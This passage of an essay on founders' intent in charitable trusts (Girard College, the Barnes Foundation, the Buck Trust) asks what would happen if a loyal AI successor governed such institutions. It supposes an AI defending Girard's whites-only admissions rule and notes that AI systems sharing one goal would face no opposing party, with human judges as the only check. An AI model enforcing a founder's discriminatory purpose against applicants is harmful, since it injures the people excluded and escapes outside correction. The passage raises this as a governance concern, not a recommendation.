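A perfectly loyal AI running Girard College would still be turning away Black children, and it would have defended the rule more capably than the private trustees did. The federal courts protected Girard's applicants from a purpose that the founder really had. In the Barnes case, the judge instead tried to serve the founder's purpose when the founder's terms got in the way. An AI that understood its founder very well might take over that judge's role, but it could not protect other people from the founder's purpose, because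 its only standard would be what the founder wanted.

Courts also rely on people with something to gain to argue the opposing side. Marin's officials had a selfish reason to oppose the San Francisco Foundation, and they made the strongest case for following Buck's words. In the Barnes case, the state attorney general was supposed to test the trustees' evidence but mostly supported them, and the judge complained about it. A government of AI systems that all shared one goal might have the same weakness in every case, because no rival heir or aggrieved county would be there to argue that the founder had meant something else.

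A founder could leave human judges with the power to overrule the AI successor. But Hobbes argued that whoever can limit a ruler holds the final power, which here would be the judges, and they would have values of their own. Stephen Girard's will restricted his school to white boys, and he would not have picked the judges who opened it to Black students in 1968.
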